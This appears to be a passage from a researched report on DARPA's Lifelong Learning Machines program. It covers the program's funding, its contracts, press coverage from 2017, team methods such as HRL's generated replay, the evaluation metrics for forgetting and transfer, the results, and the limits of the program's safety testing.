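Adding these amounts does not give the total cost of L2M. DARPA reported the $19.0 million after the year had ended, the $16.1 million for 2019 is a figure from partway through the year, and the $16.2 million is a request that Congress could still change. The program also continued into fiscal year 2022, which began in October 2021. DARPA's published forecasts for the later years of Beyond Scaling Sciences cover only the project as a whole. No L2M figures for fiscal year 2021 or later have been found, nor has an official total.

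### SRI International's contract

Phase 1 of SRI's contract was worth $1,066,830, and the option for phase 2 was worth another $1,097,750. SRI could therefore receive at most $2,164,580 for the work as agreed in January 2018. The two amounts differ by less than 3%, so DARPA was not planning a much larger effort from SRI in the second phase.

If the two phases were meant to fill the program's four years, the contract averages about $540,000 a year. At that rate, an annual budget of $16.1 million would pay for about 30 such teams. This estimate is rough, because DARPA also had to pay for testing and administration, and teams building complete systems probably cost more. Still, it suggests that DARPA spread the money over many fairly small projects.

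Iriarte (2018), in *SRI International to focus in biological memory in AI applications*, reported that DARPA had selected SRI to develop "a next-generation artificial intelligence (AI) system". SRI's project was narrower than this description. Its researchers would design algorithms based on the biology of memory, with enough money each year for perhaps two or three researchers, including overheads. The report appeared on 16 May 2018, about two weeks after DARPA presented the selected teams. The award notice had been public since the end of January, but apparently few people had noticed it.

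### How the press reported L2M in 2017

Some of the first coverage reprinted DARPA's own text. I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, ran the March announcement almost unchanged, and the Computing Community Consortium's May post was largely the summary from the call for proposals. These reprints conveyed the news accurately but also repeated DARPA's exaggerations, such as the claim that AI systems fail in any situation their makers didn't foresee.

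FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, did more of its own reporting and obtained the spokesman's comments on hardware. Its article, published the week after the call, was the most useful early account for potential bidders because it gave the deadline, the estimated start and the length of the program. The article focused on military uses such as supply chains, which is consistent with DARPA's documents. Its emphasis on circuits is less well supported, because the budget included plans for software.

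FedScoop also wrote that DARPA wanted to "altogether eliminate" the need to take systems offline for reprogramming. That is a fair description of the long-term ambition, but DARPA's plans for the first year were far more modest. FedScoop reported that such a system would be "safer" but did not mention forgetting or the limits that a system could not override, so readers did not learn what DARPA thought might make it dangerous. The article also gave no cost figure, and DARPA did not publish its request until the following month.

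Mishory, writing for Inside Defense on 20 April, gave the correct date for the call, but the headline described DARPA as soliciting "information" and the article described it as seeking "industry input". Those phrases describe a request for information, like the one on hardware that DARPA issued in November. In April, DARPA was asking for proposals that it could turn into contracts. Many of Inside Defense's readers work for military contractors, and a company that took the headline literally might have sent a few pages of comments, or waited for a call for proposals, and missed the June deadline.

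Jack Clark, who then worked at the AI company OpenAI, focused instead on the problem of forgetting and the program's safety component in his newsletter, Import AI. Both subjects appear in the objective that DARPA published in 2019. Defense One also put forgetting in its headline. The accounts that best anticipated the program's later goals came from writers who looked beyond the announcement or read it with the technical problem in mind.

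The online magazine Inverse compared the goal to a child growing up. The comparison, similar to one Turing had used in 1950, makes learning from experience easy to grasp but suggests a much broader ability than DARPA was asking for. A child learns to walk, talk and get along with other people without a predefined list of tasks. DARPA wanted a system that already performed a task, such as planning supplies, to get better at it and take on related ones.

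Inverse also raised surveillance. None of the passages that other outlets quoted from the call mention it, so it was not a stated purpose of L2M. The concern was still reasonable, because DARPA named visual recognition as an application, and a system that learns to recognise a new type of vehicle in the field could learn a new face by the same method. Unlike a frozen system, a camera system that keeps learning and replays old examples to avoid forgetting has to keep images of the people it has seen. Elastic weight consolidation avoids storing the images, but what the system has learned from them would still be difficult to delete.

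No outside critic of L2M has turned up in the 2017 coverage. FedScoop quoted only DARPA, and reprints added no second opinion. An independent researcher could have challenged DARPA's claim that AI systems could not learn during execution, or asked how DARPA would test whether a system stayed within its limits.

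## How the goals were pursued and measured after 2017

On 3 May 2018, DARPA presented the research teams it had chosen for L2M. By March 2019, it was funding 30 groups, according to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019). Over the next few years, the teams greatly reduced forgetting in some simulated tests but seldom eliminated it. They also built safety mechanisms, but we found no test of a limit that a system could not override.

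### Ideas from memory research

A team at the University of California, Irvine, planned to model the hippocampus and the cortex as two memories. In a prominent theory of mammalian memory, the hippocampus records new experiences quickly, while the cortex changes slowly and holds long-term knowledge. During sleep and quiet rest, the brain replays recent experiences so that the cortex can absorb them gradually. An ordinary neural network has to do both jobs with one set of weights. If the weights change fast enough to learn from a single event, the network can also lose old skills quickly. The team wanted its system to predict what might happen next by comparing new inputs with its memories.

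The University of Wyoming team focused on applying old knowledge to new situations. It planned to store memories as separate modules, use context to select the relevant ones, and combine them with new sensory input. For example, a robot that had learned to walk on sand and to carry a load might combine the skills to carry a load across sand. The difficulty is recognising which memories are relevant.

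These were plans, but two other teams soon had results. Researchers at Columbia University trained a network to reproduce its own weights, which is hard because the weights change as the network learns. At the University of Southern California, a robotic limb with animal-like tendons learned a walking task after five minutes of random movement. DARPA had wanted physical machines to learn from their own experience, as this limb did. But learning one task gives little evidence of whether a machine will forget it when learning another.

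### How replay works

HRL Laboratories, a research company owned jointly by Boeing and General Motors, also used the two-memory idea in its project, STELLAR (Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning Architecture). In the company's *STELLAR System Will Enable Autonomous Systems to Learn for Life* (2018), project leader Praveen Pilly described a car that would learn as it drove and then replay its recent experiences while parked.

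HRL wanted to replay old tasks without storing examples of them, so its system generated imitations. Ketz, Kolouri and Pilly (2019), in *Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal*, tested the method on Atari games:

1. One network compresses each game image into 32 numbers.
2. A memory network learns to predict the next set of numbers from the current set and the player's action.
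3. Before a new game begins, the program saves a copy of the memory network.
4. The copy starts from a random point and predicts the next moment. It then uses that prediction to make another, and so on, producing an imitation of earlier play.
5. The memory network trains on equal numbers of real sequences from the new game and imitated sequences from the old ones.

A separate network plays the games. During replay, it learns to choose the same actions as a saved copy of itself. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, this method doesn't need anyone to mark where one task ends and another begins.

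The imitations have to resemble the old tasks. In the two-weight model, a copy saved after task A has the weights (1, 0). If the copy replays the input (1, 0), it outputs 1, and training on this together with task B leads to the weights (1, −1), which solve both tasks. If the copy instead generates only the input (0, 1), which never occurred in task A, it outputs 0, and training on this together with task B sets both weights to 0. The model then outputs 0 on task A, which is worse than the 0.5 it outputs without replay.

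Ketz and colleagues saw a related effect. The imitations covered some games more than others, and the memory network's predictions tended to get worse for the games it replayed less.

### What the 134% figure measured

A memory network learned six Atari games in sequence. In slides from 2019, Pilly reported that the network's error in predicting the next frame of earlier games rose by 134% without replay and by less than 2% with it.

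Ketz and colleagues describe what appears to be the same test. The baseline was the same memory network without the imitated sequences, so the comparison isolates the effect of replay but doesn't show whether replay worked better than elastic weight consolidation or stored examples. The image-compressing network had trained in advance on 13 games, including all six in the test, so only the memory network had to learn the six games one after another.

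No agent learned to play in this test, because actions were chosen at random. When Ketz and colleagues trained an agent to play three games, replay clearly helped in only one, River Raid. In Tutankham the agent generally scored nothing with or without replay, and in Crazy Climber replay made no significant difference. The 134% figure is therefore good evidence that replay preserved predictions, but HRL had much weaker evidence that it preserved skills.

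HRL's final report, *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022), describes the six-game test again without the two percentages. In the summary, Pilly credits replay with roughly doubling the reward on old tasks, but the report's three-game results show no gain that large.

### Turning "without forgetting" into numbers

DARPA needed measures that would work for both driving and game-playing systems. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the measures that the program's evaluators and research teams developed together. Each system goes through a simulated "lifetime" that alternates periods of learning with tests on all its tasks. Its weights stay frozen during the tests.

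The following scores are invented. A car learns to drive on dry roads and then in rain, and a higher score is better.

| Time of test | Dry roads | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 20 | 10 |
| After learning dry roads | 80 | 30 |
| After learning rain | 72 | 75 |

Baker and colleagues use five measures:

- **Performance maintenance** is the average change in a task's score after the system has learned it. For dry roads, it is 72 − 80 = −8. A negative number indicates forgetting.
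- **Forward transfer** is the effect of learning one task on another that the system hasn't learned yet. Learning dry roads raised the rain score from 10 to 30, so forward transfer is 30/10 = 3.
- **Backward transfer** is the effect of learning a new task on an old one. Here it is 72/80 = 0.9.
- **Relative performance** compares the system's total score during learning with that of a learner that practises only one task, for the same amount of experience. If the car averages 60 while learning rain and the single-task learner averages 50, the result is 1.2.
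- **Sample efficiency** combines the level at which learning flattens out with the experience needed to get there. If the car reaches 75 after 200 drives and the single-task learner reaches 80 after 400, the result is (75/80) × (400/200), or about 1.9.

The threshold is 0 for performance maintenance and 1 for the other four. This car exceeds the threshold on forward transfer, relative performance and sample efficiency, even though it has forgotten some of what it learned about dry roads. Its sample efficiency is well above 1, even though the single-task learner ends up driving better in rain.

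Forward transfer is a ratio, so it can also look impressive when scores have changed very little. An improvement from 1 to 3 counts the same as one from 10 to 30. Baker and colleagues encountered starting scores close to zero, which make the ratio unstable, so they added an alternative measure, the difference between the two scores divided by their sum.

They also tried to measure how quickly a system recovers an old skill when the task returns, but gave up on this measure, partly because some systems never recovered well enough.

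### Results from five simulators

Five teams used these measures on systems they had built for different simulators. The table shows one version of each system.

| Team and task | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania, finding household objects | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
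| Teledyne, recognising objects from a drone | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| HRL, driving | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Argonne National Laboratory, exploration | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI, StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

The tasks differ too much for this to serve as a ranking. Across 18 configurations, including several versions of the same systems, Baker and colleagues found that 13 met the threshold for forward transfer but only three met the one for performance maintenance. For all the measures combined, they give two totals of thresholds met, 52 out of 90 and 45 out of 85, both a little over half.

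The result for forgetting is less bad than it looks, because a configuration had to score reliably above zero to pass. A system that remembered everything but never improved would therefore fail. HRL's driving system averaged −0.24, but its scores varied too widely between runs to be a clear sign of forgetting.

The teams also used the measures to find out what worked. SRI's StarCraft system forgot much less when it used statistics to detect changes of task, and its performance maintenance score improved from −5.68 to −0.53. This result supports Siegelmann's emphasis in 2018 on "knowing when to learn". Pennsylvania's object-finding system improved from −60.1 to 4.4 over three versions but still learned less efficiently than a single-task learner.

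Continual learning also took more computing time. Preliminary versions took 1.27 to 2.53 times as long as a single-task system to process each experience. That could matter on a small drone, where power and computing capacity are limited.

### STELLAR's final evaluation

HRL's final tests came closer to DARPA's driverless-car example than the Atari games had. In a driving simulator, STELLAR had to control a car and a motorcycle in different weather, sometimes in the opposite lane. Pilly compared STELLAR with a baseline that also kept learning but lacked most of STELLAR's protection against forgetting.

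Over 100 simulated lifetimes, STELLAR scored −9.39 on performance maintenance, compared with −33.51 for the baseline. This was a large improvement, but the target was 6, so STELLAR was still forgetting old tasks when it was meant to get better at them. In the abstract, Pilly lists three measures on which STELLAR exceeded its targets, and performance maintenance is not among them.

STELLAR's performance relative to single-task learners was 2.47, against 2.31 for the baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the tasks came in shorter, repeated blocks, STELLAR again forgot much less than the baseline but had lower relative performance, 2.20 against 2.86. Most of the advantage over single-task learners therefore did not come from STELLAR's special components.

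The component that mattered most for memory in these tests was a method related to elastic weight consolidation. When HRL removed it, performance maintenance fell from −5.18 to −40.98 in a smaller test. An earlier version of STELLAR had shown no significant loss without it, which Pilly took as a sign of how much careful tuning matters.

Generated replay did not repeat its success from the Atari test. In an earlier driving evaluation, increasing the number of replays tenfold lowered performance maintenance from 1.33 to −3.31, although the overall trend was not statistically clear. Pilly concluded that stored real experiences may be better for preserving old skills, while generated ones may help with new tasks. If so, a car would need to keep some old data.

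Forward transfer was also very different in the final evaluation. Earlier versions had scored a ratio of about 12, but for the final one Pilly used the alternative formula and reported 0.014, equivalent to a ratio of only about 1.03. The system and the tests had also changed, so the formula may not explain the whole difference. Still, there is reason for caution about the "about 3.5x improvement" in forward transfer that Pilly gives in the abstract.

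### Safety without a test of fixed limits

None of the five measures covers the limits that DARPA announced in 2017. In DARPA's *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), a collection of workshop presentations, Pilly lists an additional measure called "Learn Burn" for safe adaptation to new tasks, but his results do not include a score for it.

HRL built two safety mechanisms. One monitors uncertainty in the system's predictions to detect danger, then overrides the normal controller with a short emergency action. According to Pilly, it prevented about 70% of collisions with surprise obstacles in the driving simulator. Random emergency actions prevented 25%, and an ordinary agent trained without obstacles prevented none.

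The other is an "instinct" network, which learns before deployment to steer the system away from hazards while it explores a new task. In a simulator for safe learning, it reduced safety violations by a factor of about 10,000 compared with a standard learning agent.

Both mechanisms improve safety, and the emergency mechanism can override the main controller. But a system that still hits about 30% of surprise obstacles is not staying within a guaranteed limit. Like the braking check, both mechanisms also have the weakness of relying on what the system has learned. A direct test of DARPA's goal would let a system keep learning, reward it for crossing a fixed boundary, and check whether it stayed within that boundary. No such test has turned up in the published L2M results.

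Pilly suggested that the emergency mechanism might be slowing STELLAR's learning, but had not yet tested this.

### From simulators to military use

No evidence has been found that an L2M system learned during a real military operation. The main evaluations of the five large systems took place in simulators. At the October 2021 workshop, Teledyne said it was testing its software on a real drone, the SkyRaider, and SRI said it was still looking for partners in military surveillance and command.

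Teledyne also tested its method outside the simulator, on a recycling task with 27 types of object. It classified 88.1% correctly, compared with 64.0% for a conventional system. This suggests the technology had practical uses, but sorting waste is a much more controlled task than responding to an unexpected event in combat.

*Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)*, Teledyne's final report (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022), recommended looking for opportunities to add these capabilities to existing AI systems and doing more research on learning in highly complex environments. HRL obtained internal funding to continue its work on rare driving situations.

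### When the program ended

DARPA does not appear to have published an end date, but the contract dates suggest that L2M wound down in the first half of 2022. Teledyne's contract ran from 23 March 2018 to 31 March 2022, and HRL's from June 2018 to May 2022. Both lasted about four years, as DARPA had planned, so the program seems to have run past October 2021 because work started late, rather than because DARPA extended it. Other teams may have finished at different times, since DARPA used contracts and grants of varying lengths.

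### Learning during use in 2025 and 2026

The number of deployed AI systems that now learn by updating their own weights is hard to establish, and no survey counting them has turned up. The forum post on continual learning safety recommended an alternative design, in which the weights stay frozen and the system keeps written notes.

Notes avoid the original cause of catastrophic forgetting, because adding a new one doesn't change the old ones. But a system can overlook the right note or follow an outdated one, so its performance on old tasks can still fall.

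Researchers still measure lifelong learning much as the L2M teams did. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) presents a benchmark for AI agents whose metrics include forward transfer, backward transfer and sample efficiency. Transfer measures use only an agent's scores, so they can reveal forgetting whether the agent stores what it learns in its weights or in notes.
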